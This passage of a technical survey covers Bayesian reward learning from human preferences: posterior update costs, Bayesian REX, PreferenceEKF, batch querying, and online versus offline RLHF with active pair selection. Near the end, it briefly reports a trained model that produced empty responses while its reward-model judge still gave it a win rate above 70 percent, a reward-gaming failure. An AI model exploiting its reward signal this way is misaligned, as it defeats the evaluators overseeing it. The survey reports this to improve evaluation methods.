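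The learned rewards were also tested on a physical arm that carried a knife through a kitchen and had to keep clear of a stove and a cat. After ten simulated answers, the arm kept the knife away from both when it used the reward learned with the informed prior. With the standard method, it still carried the knife much closer to the cat when the demonstrations had neglected the cat.

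## Updating the posterior after each answer and what it costs

Updating a posterior over 64 continuous weights can take minutes, and any question that depends on the last answer has to wait for it.

### The parts of a round

The table gives rough times for each step of the elicitation loop, and for training a new policy, in a session of 60 answers about an Atari game. The program asks questions one at a time or in batches of ten.

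| Part of a round | Time each | 60 single questions | Six batches of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person answers | 4 seconds | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Search through 499,500 pairs | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Rerun of the random walk | 5 minutes | 5 hours | 30 minutes |
| New bound for a policy already measured | under 1 second | under 1 minute | a few seconds |
| Training of a new policy | 10 hours or more | 600 hours | 60 hours |

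These figures come from different systems, so only their relative sizes matter. The answering time is the pace at which people used clips of one or two seconds to teach Christiano and colleagues' simulated robot to do backflips. The search time assumes 1,000 posterior samples, 64 features and a machine that does ten billion operations a second. The times for the random walk and the policy come from Brown and colleagues. Even if nobody trains a new policy, a person who answers one question at a time spends four minutes answering and five hours waiting.

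The search can take much longer if the program constructs each question. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, measured 36 to 146 seconds per question on four simulated tasks, including the time to sample the posterior. At those rates, 60 questions take from 36 minutes to almost two and a half hours. Biyik et al. mention that participants in an earlier study of this kind raised concerns about its speed.

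Some problems have too many options to list. Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2020), in *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization*, help a person choose a set of items under a budget when about $2^{99}$ sets are possible. Their program must solve an integer optimisation problem at every step to choose which two sets to compare.

Since the parts differ so much in cost, a program can weigh the cost of each one separately. *QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026) does this for design problems with several conflicting goals. At each step, the program can test a design (cost 5), ask for a comparison (cost 1), or ask how much one feature would have to change to make two designs equally good (cost 1.15). It picks the action with the highest expected gain per unit of cost. The 1.15 figure comes from a study of 83 roofing professionals, who needed about 15 percent more time and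 effort for the adjustment question than for a comparison. So the program asks for an adjustment only if it expects at least 15 percent more information from it than from a comparison.

On the hardest of four test problems, this policy ended with an average loss of 2.82, compared with 3.90 for a version that asked only for comparisons. This is weak evidence because there were only five simulated runs, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The division of the budget is more useful, with about 92 percent going to testing designs. Testing a design corresponds to training a policy in reward learning, so it makes sense to decide separately when to train instead of training in every round.

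### How Bayesian REX saves computation

Five minutes for a random walk is already a large saving. To see where it comes from, let

- $m$ be the number of recordings,
- $T$ the number of steps in each recording,
- $N$ the number of weight vectors that the walk tries,
- $|R|$ the number of operations in one pass of the reward network over one step, and
- $k$ the number of features.

Suppose first that any weight in the network may change. Each proposal then alters the reward of every step, so the program has to run the whole network on all $mT$ steps again. For $N$ proposals the cost is

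$$O(mTN|R|)$$

Bayesian REX changes only the last layer, so a recording's return is $w\cdot\Phi(\tau)$ and the stored totals $\Phi(\tau)$ stay the same for every proposal. The program runs the network on all $mT$ steps once, and afterwards needs only $k$ multiplications per recording for each proposal. The total falls to

$$O(mT|R| + mkN)$$

The layer sizes that Brown and colleagues list imply roughly five million multiplications per pass through the network. For 12 recordings of 1,000 steps each, 64 features and 100,000 proposals, the first formula gives $6\times10^{15}$ multiplications. The second gives $6\times10^{10}$ for the initial pass over the recordings and fewer than $10^8$ for the whole random walk. This reduces the total by a factor of almost 100,000, the number of proposals, because the network processes the recordings once instead of once per proposal.

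Both formulas leave out the Bradley-Terry terms, one for each answer. With 66 answers, these add little to the 768 multiplications per proposal. If someone ranked a thousand recordings and used every pair, each proposal would require 499,500 terms and 64,000 multiplications, so the terms would account for most of the computation.

Generating 100,000 samples took five minutes, or about 3 milliseconds each, on a laptop that wasn't using its graphics processor. The older demonstration-based method took more than ten hours per sample even with a powerful graphics card, so 100,000 samples would take over a century.

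Sharing feature counts across samples also reduces the computation needed for the bound. In a small problem with $|S|$ states, calculating a policy's exact return takes on the order of $|S|^3$ operations, so doing it separately for each of $N$ samples takes $O(N|S|^3)$. Calculating the policy's $k$ feature counts once and reusing them takes $O(|S|^3 + Nk)$. For an Atari policy, rollouts replace the exact calculation, and they can take more computation than evaluating the samples. The idle policy in Beam Rider lasts almost 100,000 steps, so 100 rollouts require about ten million passes through the feature network, but the program runs them only once per policy. After each new answer, computing the bound takes 624,000 multiplications (9,750 samples times 64 features) and a sort.

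### When the stored numbers stop being valid

All these savings depend on the features staying the same. If engineers retrain the feature network on the new answers, every stored total and sampled weight vector is out of date because it was computed from the old features. The program then has to process all the recordings and rollouts again and start a new walk. Training the network took Brown and colleagues 60,000 updates in most games. In their Breakout test, they kept the features and reran only the walk. This was reasonable for two new recordings, but rerunning the walk couldn't have helped if the features had left out what made those recordings different.

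Training a new policy takes even longer. Brown and colleagues trained each of theirs on 50 million frames of play. If that takes ten hours, one new policy takes as long as 120 reruns of the random walk, not counting the rollouts needed for its bound. This is a strong reason to collect many answers between training runs when an interactive method shows people the latest policy, even if updating the posterior takes no time.

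### Rerunning, warm starts and reweighting

Rerunning MCMC after each answer is the simplest way to update. It makes no assumption about the shape of the posterior, and a long enough walk gives the right answer. But each rerun also goes back over all the earlier answers. After the first answer the program processes one answer term per proposal, and after the sixtieth it processes 60. Over the session this adds up to

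$$1 + 2 + \dots + 60 = \frac{60\times 61}{2} = 1{,}830$$

terms per proposal. A method that processes each answer once would handle 60. Batches of ten reduce the 1,830 to 210.

One answer usually changes the posterior only a little, so a new walk can start where the last one ended. Zhou and Biyik did this in their tests of last-layer MCMC. They discarded 500 warm-up steps before the first question but only 20 after each later answer, and kept 500 steps each time. This warm start shortens only the discarded part of the walk, and it's risky after a surprising answer. The two new recordings in Breakout changed the posterior a lot, and a walk that started among the old weights might need far more than 20 steps to reach the new ones.

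Reweighting avoids the walk by keeping the old samples and multiplying each sample's weight by the probability of the new answer under that sample. With $S$ samples, this takes $O(S)$ operations. To find the bound, the program sorts the returns and adds up the weights until they reach 5 percent. Burnat updates 2,048 samples this way.

The weakness is that a few samples end up with most of the weight. If $\omega_s$ is the weight of sample $s$ and the weights sum to one, the effective sample size is

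$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{1}{\sum_s \omega_s^2}$$

In the brick game, we can treat the three candidates as three samples. They start with equal weights and an effective sample size of 3. After the person prefers M to D2, the weights become 0.635, 0.333 and 0.032, and the effective sample size falls to 1.94.

Burnat's program resamples when the effective size drops below half the number of samples, which is 1.5 in the brick game. It draws a new set from the old one, with probabilities equal to the weights, and then resets the weights to be equal. If the person prefers M twice more, the effective size falls to 1.52 and then to 1.28, so the program resamples. The chance that all three draws are (1, 1) is about two in three, and the candidate that makes upper bricks harmful is almost certain to disappear. No later answer can bring it back, because updating multiplies its weight, which is now zero.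 The bound would then leave out a danger that still has a nonzero probability under the exact posterior.

Starting with more samples delays this problem, but not for long. A reliable answer that splits the samples evenly halves their effective number, so about 13 such answers would reduce the 9,750 samples of Bayesian REX to about one. Running a few steps of the random walk after each resampling would spread the copies out again. Reweighting therefore works best for postponing reruns of the walk, which are still needed whenever the effective sample size gets low.

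It also works better with fewer weights, because the samples then cover the possibilities more densely. Burnat's problems had three or five weights. The number can be kept similarly small for language models if existing scoring models rate each response on a few qualities. *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) presents a method that learns only how much a user cares about each of three or four qualities, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour.

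Oh and colleagues also change the update. They multiply a candidate's probability by $1-\gamma$ if it agrees with the answer and by $\gamma$ if it disagrees, however large the difference in reward. This protects the estimate from a wrong guess about the person's reliability, $\beta$, and prevents a single mistaken answer from eliminating the true weights. With simulated users, responses based on their method won 84 percent of the time against responses based on the standard update.

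The choice also affects the bound. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and a factor of 0.5 for the tie, the harmful candidate in the brick game would have a probability of 6.7 percent instead of 3.2 percent after the answer that M is better than D2, and M's bound would stay at −1. So the assumption about how people answer can matter as much as the accuracy of the computation.

### Approximating the posterior with a simpler distribution

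To process each answer only once, a program has to store the posterior in a compact form. A Gaussian needs only a mean and a covariance matrix, but a Gaussian multiplied by a Bradley-Terry probability is no longer a Gaussian. Several methods therefore approximate the product with a new Gaussian or another simple distribution.

Variational inference turns the update into an optimisation problem. It chooses a family of distributions $q_\theta$ and adjusts the settings $\theta$ to maximise

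$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q_\theta}\big[\log P(\text{answers}\mid w) + \log p(w) - \log q_\theta(w)\big]$$

The first two terms of the objective favour weights that fit the answers and the prior. The last term keeps the distribution from shrinking to a single point. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Preference Construction* that this method brings an update to under one second. They need the speed because their program looks several questions ahead and has to update the posterior for many hypothetical answers before it asks a question. The gradient of the objective is estimated from random samples and can be very noisy, so they rewrite the sampling step to reduce the noise.

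Distributions fitted in this way tend to be narrower than the true posterior. This has little effect on the average reward, but it matters for the performance bound, which depends on the tail. Variational estimates were also too unreliable for choosing questions in the apprenticeship learning work described earlier.

Bourdache and colleagues keep the posterior Gaussian by adding a hidden number to each answer. This number is the difference in value that the person perceived, including some Gaussian noise. Knowing it would make the update exact and simple. But the answer gives only its sign, so the program repeatedly draws plausible values with that sign and averages the resulting Gaussians. An average of different Gaussians isn't generally a Gaussian, so treating it as one is a further approximation.

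The Laplace approximation finds the most probable weights and fits a Gaussian to the curvature of the posterior around them. For a linear reward this takes little computation, since the posterior's curvature is the prior's curvature plus the Fisher information of each answer. It's much harder for a whole neural network. Zhou and Biyik retrained the network on all the answers before each approximation, and the method was slow and inaccurate in their tests. The approximation also describes only one peak of the posterior, so it misses any other set of weights that explains the answers equally well.

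A Gaussian process infers the reward of each trajectory from the others, assuming that similar trajectories have similar rewards, instead of using a fixed list of weights. This allows curved relationships between features and reward, but a standard fit takes on the order of $n^3$ operations for $n$ trajectories. Sixty answers involve at most 120 trajectories, so fitting is fast. A thousand answers can involve 2,000, and each fit then takes billions of operations. Biyik and colleagues mention slow refitting of this kind as one reason to ask questions in batches.

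Ensembles avoid posterior calculations, but they need more computation as the number of networks grows, and each network has to train on old answers as well as new ones so that it still fits the old ones. Engineers can reduce this computation by sharing one frozen network among the members and training only a small "head" (a few layers on top) for each. Zhou and Biyik used such heads for robot tasks with camera images, where the shared network turned each image into 512 numbers.

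Small heads all share any error in the frozen features, so they can all make the same mistake. An ensemble of five also can't represent a 5 percent probability, because each member stands for 20 percent. Its 5th percentile is close to the lowest of the five predictions, and retraining one member can change it a lot. This may partly explain why the ensemble bounds for Beam Rider ranked policy D below policy A.

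### Kalman filtering with PreferenceEKF

Zhou and Biyik's PreferenceEKF keeps a Gaussian over the weights of a neural reward network and processes each answer once. It uses an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool in robotics and navigation for revising an estimate as noisy measurements arrive. Here the estimate is of the network's weights, and the measurements are the person's answers.

A filter for all the weights would be too large. A network with 17 inputs and two layers of 64 units has about 5,400 weights, so their covariance matrix would have 29 million entries. PreferenceEKF allows the weights to vary in only 200 directions, which reduces the matrix to 40,000 entries. It works as follows:

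1. Train the network on eight labelled comparisons for 420 steps, and save the weights after each step.
2. Drop the first 20 sets of weights and keep every second one after that, which leaves 200. Find the main directions in which they differ, and store these as the columns of a matrix $\mathbf{A}$.
3. Describe any network by 200 numbers $z$, with weights $\theta = \mathbf{A}z + \theta_*$, where $\theta_*$ is the last saved set. Start with a Gaussian over $z$ centred on zero.
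4. Draw 100 values of $z$, turn each into a network, and use them to find the pair with the highest information gain.
5. Ask about that pair, update the Gaussian with the answer, and return to step 4.

For the update, let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the current mean and covariance, $p$ the predicted chance that the person prefers trajectory $A$, and $y$ the answer, which is 1 for $A$ and 0 for $B$. The filter replaces the curved Bradley-Terry function with a straight line whose slope is

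$$H = \beta\,p(1-p)\,\big(\nabla R(A)-\nabla R(B)\big)$$

where $\nabla R$ shows how the return changes with $z$. It then calculates

$$K = \frac{\Sigma H^\top}{H\Sigma H^\top + V},\qquad \mu' = \mu + K(y-p),\qquad \Sigma' = \Sigma - KH\Sigma$$

The estimate moves in proportion to the surprise, $y-p$. The gain, $K$, is large when something that affects the answer is uncertain, and small when the noise level, $V$, is high. Zhou and Biyik set $V$ to 0.07. They also add a little variance before each update, so that the variance never reaches zero and later answers can still change the estimate.

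A straight line fits the curve well only near the point where the filter draws it, so Zhou and Biyik redraw it around the revised estimate five times for each answer. The brick game shows why this is worthwhile. Suppose the upper weight can be any number and has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 2/3, the same as for the three candidates. The person prefers M to D2.

| Update | Mean of upper weight | Variance | Bound for M |
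|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.7 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Kalman filter, one line | 0.56 | 0.10 | 2.1 |
| Kalman filter, line redrawn | 0.57 | 0.27 | 1.1 |

An approximation can be good enough to predict answers and still be too confident for a safety bound. All the methods estimate the mean roughly correctly, but the filter with a single line is far too confident, giving M a bound of 2.1, slightly above D2's bound of 2, when the correct figure is 0.7. Redrawing the line removes much of the error but leaves the bound too high. This is partly because the noise level of 0.07 suits Zhou and Biyik's simulated people, who made mistakes in about 5 to 15 percent of answers, while the player in the brick game is less reliable.

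Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 sets of recordings from D4RL, a public collection of simulated control tasks. The tasks included running robots, a robotic hand that twirls a pen, and mazes. Each method received 60 answers after the first eight, and they ran each test 12 times with different random seeds. The score was the log-likelihood of held-out answers, averaged over the whole session, so learning quickly raised the score, as did a good final result.

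| Method | Score relative to PreferenceEKF | Gain from choosing questions over random ones |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0 | 0.01 |
| Last-layer MCMC | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Ensemble of five networks | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Laplace approximation | −0.21 | 0.04 |
| Dropout | −0.25 | −0.02 |

PreferenceEKF clearly beat every method except last-layer MCMC, where the difference was not statistically significant. Its advantage was speed, with an average runtime of 12.1 minutes, against 354.6 for the Laplace approximation and 780.2 for last-layer MCMC. It was also roughly five times faster than the ensemble. Zhou and Biyik report a speedup of more than 40 times over MCMC, though the two runtimes imply a factor of about 64.

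The researchers acknowledge that the comparison favours PreferenceEKF, because the other methods retrained on all the answers after every question. In a second test, they limited the other methods to the same amount of computation per update. The ensemble, dropout and the Laplace approximation then failed to learn, while last-layer MCMC still worked but remained slower. PreferenceEKF was also more accurate when every method used only five posterior samples, so its advantage didn't come only from using more samples. Its runtime grew more slowly than that of ensembles or dropout as the networks became larger.

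The last column of the table shows that choosing questions by information gain helped the ensemble a lot, but for PreferenceEKF the improvement over random questions was not statistically significant. Most of PreferenceEKF's advantage seems to come from learning more from each answer, whatever the question. It took 12.1 minutes when choosing questions by information gain and 9.9 minutes with random questions, so the search added little time.

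A model is well calibrated if events it gives a 70 percent probability happen about 70 percent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. PreferenceEKF had the lowest average calibration error of the five methods and the second-best Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities), behind the ensemble. Both results come from one task with three random seeds. In calibration plots for all the tasks, PreferenceEKF and last-layer MCMC also did better than the other methods.

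Better predictions didn't produce better policies. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the learned rewards, all five methods produced policies that performed similarly, either as well as policies trained on the true reward or slightly worse. On crowdsourced answers from real people, no method predicted preferences well, and none did better with chosen questions than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the crowd held several conflicting preferences, which a Gaussian with a single peak can't represent.

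PreferenceEKF is also sensitive to its noise settings. Too little measurement noise made it overfit after a few questions, and too much stopped it from learning. Zhou and Biyik say it's unclear whether the approach will work for reward models as large as today's general-purpose language models. For image tasks, they already had to restrict it to a small head on a frozen network, where it performed about as well as an ensemble.

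PreferenceEKF has two drawbacks that the runtimes don't show. First, it lets all layers of its network vary, so a policy's average feature totals no longer give its return under every sample. To compute the bound, the program has to run each sampled network on every step of the policy's rollouts, which Bayesian REX avoided. Second, the filter doesn't need to store old answers, but it has no simple way to remove an answer once it has used it to update the posterior. If a rater turns out to have misunderstood the task, engineers will want the original answers to start again.

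### Asking in batches

Asking questions in batches means the posterior is updated once for several answers. Biyik and colleagues chose ten questions at a time from a pool of 500,000, which took about 3 to 4 seconds per question, compared with 36 to 146 seconds when questions were chosen one at a time. They acknowledge that the comparison may be biased, because the slower method constructed its questions while the batch methods searched a pool. Even without that difference, the slower method would have to sample the posterior and recalculate the information gain ten times as often.

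Choosing the ten questions with the highest individual information gain doesn't work well, because they are often nearly the same question. In the brick game, asking M against D2 gives 0.48 bits. Adding the separate gains for two copies suggests 0.97 bits, but together they give only 0.74, because the first answer makes the second more predictable. Finding the batch that gives the most information as a whole would solve this, but there are about $2\times10^{16}$ ways to choose ten questions from a shortlist of 200.

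Biyik and colleagues' best method uses a determinantal point process, a probability model that favours varied sets. Each question has an information gain $q_i$, and each pair of questions has a similarity $s$ between 0 and 1, which depends on how close their feature differences are. In its simplest form, the model scores a batch of two as

$$q_1^2\,q_2^2\,(1-s^2)$$

Two copies of the same question have $s = 1$ and score zero. For larger batches, the score is the determinant of a matrix built from the same quantities. The program adds one question at a time, choosing whichever raises the score most. A simpler alternative, successive elimination, repeatedly finds the two most similar questions on the shortlist and removes the less informative one until ten remain.

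The researchers compared six ways to build a batch on five simulated tasks, with 100 random reward functions per task and simulated people who never made mistakes. The determinantal method learned fastest on four tasks, and successive elimination learned fastest on the fifth, a lunar landing game. Picking the most informative questions regardless of how similar they were came last overall. Over the first four minutes of each session, the determinantal method also learned more than asking random questions or constructing questions one at a time.

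Ten people then answered 150 questions each on a driving task and on a task where a robot tosses an object into a basket. Successive elimination chose the questions in batches. About 70 answers were enough for sensible driving and about 100 for sensible tossing. The study had no group that answered questions one at a time, so it doesn't measure how many extra answers batching required.

Varying the questions within a batch can't replace updating after each answer. Suppose a batch in the brick game contains L against D2 and M against D2. If the person prefers L, the second question is worth another 0.24 bits. If the person prefers D2, which happens a third of the time, upper bricks are almost certainly harmful and the second question is worth only 0.05 bits. A program that asked one question at a time would update on that first answer and ask a different question instead. Biyik and colleagues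 saw the same trade-off in the driving task, where larger batches took less time per question but needed more questions.

Batches also allow several people to answer at once, if they have the same preferences. With one person, the program can prepare the next batch while the person answers the current one, but it then chooses that batch without the answers still coming in.

Early answers usually change the posterior most, so Biyik and colleagues suggest starting with small batches and increasing their size. For example, batches of 1, 2, 4, 8, 15 and 30 cover 60 answers with six reruns of the random walk. This takes about 30 minutes, the same as six batches of ten, but the program would update the posterior three times by the seventh answer instead of waiting until the tenth for its first update.

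## Interactive questions compared with a fixed dataset

An interactive method has to reduce the number of answers needed by enough to justify the updating, retraining and waiting it adds. It can do this by showing people behaviour from the latest policy or by selecting better pairs for them to compare. Many studies change both at once, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes.

### Early tests

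In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested the value of fresh data by asking all their questions at the start of training, using 700 simulated answers for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. The results were poor. The policy's behaviour kept changing while the comparisons stayed the same, so the reward network captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it repeated the same rally endlessly.

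Selection was less reliable. Random pairs worked better in some tasks than the pairs on which the three reward networks disagreed most.

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested a program that chose pairs to ask about from a fixed collection of recordings, learned a reward from the answers, and trained a policy on the same recordings without collecting new data. They scored policies on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and a policy trained on the true reward gets 100. In a small maze, choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement gave 93.5, against 78.2 for random pairs. Fifteen answers were enough to get close to 100.

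Twelve of the 17 standard tasks were useless for such a test. Replacing every reward with zero or a constant reduced performance on them by less than 20 percent, so a good score was weak evidence about the quality of the learned reward. Choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement worked better than choosing them at random on four of the other five tasks and worse on the fifth, a traffic simulation. When Shin and colleagues measured disagreement with dropout instead of an ensemble, it did worse than random choice on four of the five. Each result is an average of only three runs.

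The brick game shows how the two sources of improvement interact. Suppose again that the three candidate reward functions are equally likely. In an old collection of games, nine out of ten hit two lower bricks, like D2, and the tenth also hits one upper brick, like S. Policy M's games hit two lower bricks and either two or four upper bricks, with equal probability. The table gives the expected information from one comparison, in bits.

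| Source of both games | Random pair | Best pair |
|---|---|---|
| Old collection | 0.019 | 0.107 |
| Fresh games by M | 0.158 | 0.315 |

Only 18 percent of random pairs from the old collection differ in upper bricks, so selection makes a question more than five times as informative. Half of the random pairs of M's games differ, so selection only doubles the information. In this example, fresh data helps more than selection and also reduces the benefit of selection. The old games are still useful, because comparing one of M's four-brick games with D2 would give 0.58 bits.

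### Fresh responses without new human answers

Language-model researchers distinguish between offline and online alignment. An offline method trains the model directly on a fixed set of labelled pairs. An online method has the current model write new responses during training, which a person or an automated system must then judge.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, gave the online and offline methods the same labels. The offline method trained on them directly, while the online method used them to train a preference model that judged new responses. Any advantage of the online method therefore required no extra human answers.

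A model with 11 billion parameters stood in for the human raters, and most of the trained models had 770 million. Both methods used the same loss. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, it is

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}-c\right)^2$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $c$ is a constant. The loss is smallest when training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response by $c$ more than that of the rejected one.

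Tang and colleagues compared models whose output probabilities had moved equally far from the starting model's, as measured by KL divergence. Online training generally performed better on all four datasets, and its best result was also higher on each. The advantage was largest for summarising text and giving helpful answers.

The online method does better because it trains on responses close to what the model would currently write. To test whether a wider range of responses explained the advantage instead, the researchers saved every pair from the online runs, about 128,000 per run, shuffled them and trained an offline model on the result. On most datasets, this model did little better than the ordinary offline model, although it had the same pairs and labels as the online one. A little shuffling did no harm, but a lot of it reduced performance sharply.

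The quality of the responses mattered less than whether the starting model had generated any of them. Offline training improved the starting model only slightly when both responses in every pair came from a model that had already finished online training. It worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model. A team that can collect data only once should therefore collect responses from the model it is about to train.

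Tang and colleagues also found that offline training made the preferred responses less likely. The loss allows this because it depends only on how likely the preferred response is relative to the rejected one. Halving the preferred response's probability and quartering the rejected response's changes the loss as much as doubling the preferred response's probability and leaving the rejected response's unchanged. Offline models became better at identifying the preferred response in the dataset, reaching 60 to 70 percent accuracy, but they wrote worse responses than the online models.

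On votes from Chatbot Arena, however, the shuffled data came close to online performance. It also matched online training when the researchers used a simpler loss that only raises the probability of preferred responses. Larger models narrowed the gap between shuffled and online data on two of three tasks, but the gap between ordinary offline data and online training closed more slowly.

During online training, a fixed preference model became less accurate on the policy's responses as the policy moved away from the original data. People eventually have to label the new responses.

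### Matching 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000

A Google DeepMind team tested what happens when the rater also judges fresh responses. An earlier study from the same group, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, had found that well-chosen queries could greatly reduce the number of answers a reward model needs. The language model stayed fixed throughout that study, so its gain came from selection and not from a changing policy. In March 2026, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, combined selection with continuous training of both models. They compared four algorithms:

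- Offline RLHF collects all the choices from the starting model's responses, fits a reward model, and then trains the language model.
- Periodic RLHF collects 25,600 choices at a time. After each round it retrains both models from their starting points on all the choices so far, and it uses the new language model to write the next responses.
- Online RLHF updates both models after every 64 choices. It writes 16 responses to each prompt and sends two of them, picked at random, to the rater.
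- Information-directed exploration works like online RLHF, but it sends the pair on which an ensemble disagrees most.

Even the offline version trains its language model on fresh responses scored by the reward model, so it already has the advantage that Tang and colleagues measured. Any further gain from interactive questions must have a different source.

All four algorithms started from a version of Gemma, Google's open language model, with 9 billion parameters. The rater was a program based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which the team had trained on real human choices. It scored both responses, turned the difference into a Bradley-Terry probability and used it to draw a choice at random. The training set had 200,000 prompts on subjects from coding to creative writing, with one choice per prompt. The final evaluation used another 1,000 prompts, and the same rater calculated how often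 it would choose the trained model's response over the starting model's.

The ensemble had 100 members, all small networks on top of the reward model's main network. Each member added the output of a trainable network to that of a fixed random one. The random networks help keep the members' predictions different where there is little data. The whole ensemble increased the parameter count by less than 5 percent. For each prompt, the program chose from all 120 pairs of its 16 responses the pair with the greatest variance in predicted choice probability.

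One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The ensemble agreed most about the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. It disagreed most about "positive" and "Neutral", where the rater's choice would settle which label fits the comment better.

Earlier online methods often improved for a while and then deteriorated sharply. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with a small change to the training signal, which they call an affirmative nudge:

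$$\text{signal} = p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

Here $p$ is the reward model's estimate of the chance that the rater prefers a response to its partner, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. A pair with $p = 0.6$ gives signals of 0.1 and −0.1 before $\epsilon$ is added. Adding $\epsilon = 0.01$ changes them to 0.11 and −0.09, so training favours raising probabilities over lowering them. This may counteract the decline in the probability of preferred responses that Tang and colleagues observed, though Asghari and colleagues don't test that explanation.

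Information-directed exploration used fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline RLHF with 200,000. This is a more than tenfold reduction, compared with two- to fivefold reductions in earlier work.

The widely quoted thousandfold saving is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each method's win rate $w$ after $n$ choices:

$$w(n)=1-0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between methods. According to the fitted curves, information-directed exploration with a million choices would match offline RLHF with a billion. For the saving to grow from tenfold at 20,000 choices to a thousandfold at a million, $b$ must be about 2.2 times as large for the new method. The experiments stopped at 200,000 choices, so the projection extends one curve to five times the tested range and the other to 5,000 times. A small error in either exponent would greatly change the projected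 saving.

The win-rate curves for periodic and online RLHF lie well above the offline curve, so part of the gain comes from fresh data without any selection. But neither method matches the win rate of information-directed exploration, as the newsletter article *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP* also points out. The tenfold figure applies to the full method, and the paper doesn't give a comparable figure for online training alone.

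The difference between the offline and online curves also reflects more than fresh data, because the online version uses the nudge and trains the language model partly on the best and worst of 16 responses instead of on random pairs. The difference between the online and information-directed curves is a cleaner measure of selection. The information-directed version has a more complex reward network, but Asghari and colleagues found that such a network didn't help the other algorithms, so selection seems to have made a substantial difference in this simulation.

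### When random pairs do as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat*, published a month later, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It compares random and active selection in online direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on labelled pairs without a separate reward model. The model generated new responses throughout training in both cases, so the comparison isolates the effect of the selection method.

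The active method first kept the prompts for which the model's responses were most uncertain. From these, it chose the pairs of responses with the largest difference in implicit reward, which measures how much training has raised the probability of a response. The researchers used models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and three datasets, which covered harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. The labels came from three reward models of varying quality and from OpenAI's GPT-5 family.

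Random pairs gave a higher win rate, averaged over three runs, than actively selected pairs in 17 of 27 combinations of dataset, model and judge. They gave the higher rate in all six comparisons that used a GPT-5 judge. For example, with the full GPT-5 model as judge, the model trained on random pairs won 54.7 percent of the time against the model it started from, and the one trained on selected pairs won 49.0 percent. Each cycle of questions and updates took 180.93 seconds with active selection, 20.2 times as long as the 8.95 seconds with random selection.

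Active selection looked better in some runs that were prone to collapse. The researchers measured general ability as average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. When they trained Gemma-2B, a small model, to be harmless, random pairs lowered its accuracy by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, while actively selected pairs hardly changed it. Results with random pairs varied enormously between runs, and a single collapse in three runs could account for the 9.6-point drop.

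This protection was unreliable. On the instruction-following data, selected pairs reduced the accuracy of a Llama model by an average of 9.4 points with one judge, while random pairs raised it by 1.1. With another judge, both methods reduced accuracy by more than 9 points in two of the three models.

Win rates didn't reveal these collapses. In one Gemma-2B run, the model gave empty responses to all 16 test prompts after 500 steps, yet the reward model that had supplied the labels gave it a win rate above 70 percent. A comparison of data-collection methods therefore needs at least one measure that doesn't depend on the model used as the judge.

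The researchers suggest that random pairs did well because a capable model's own responses are already good training data. The same holds in the brick game, where random pairs of M's games were more informative than the best pair of old games.

One weakness of random sampling is that it rarely shows people responses the model is unlikely to write. If the best response has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sampled, a set of 16 will include it less than 2 percent of the time, so selecting from that set will usually miss it. Some methods address this by adding a bonus to the reward for rarely sampled responses. Li, Oh and Li (2025) prove in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that a common form of this bonus has no effect on the trained policy under the usual KL penalty. Under several other penalties, it favours responses that the starting model already writes often. Their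 corrected bonus generally gave better results than ordinary online training.

Very one-sided preferences are a problem for both random and active methods. If two responses differ by 10 units of reward, a person will pick the worse one about once in 22,000 comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model, so a typical answer gives little information about the size of the gap. According to *Avoiding exp(R) Scaling in RLHF Through Preference-Based Exploration*, the number of answers that earlier online methods need grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and the paper's method reduces this to polynomial growth.

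### Selecting pairs for fine-tuning

*ActiveUltraFeedback* tests selection on a much more varied set of responses. Thirty open models from 12 families each answered about 60,000 prompts. For each prompt, a selection rule then picked two of the answers and a language model judged them. The program updated its reward estimates before the next batch of prompts.

The researchers used each finished dataset in two tests. In one, they used DPO to fine-tune a language model with 8 billion parameters and measured its average improvement on four benchmarks. In the other, they trained a reward model and tested how well it recognised good responses. They treated differences below 0.008 in the first test and 0.02 in the second as noise.

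| Pair chosen for each prompt | Fine-tuning | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain outcome | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two responses that may each be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Likely best and likely worst | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Best and worst after judging all 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Large and small Qwen model, no judging | +0.137 | +0.100 |

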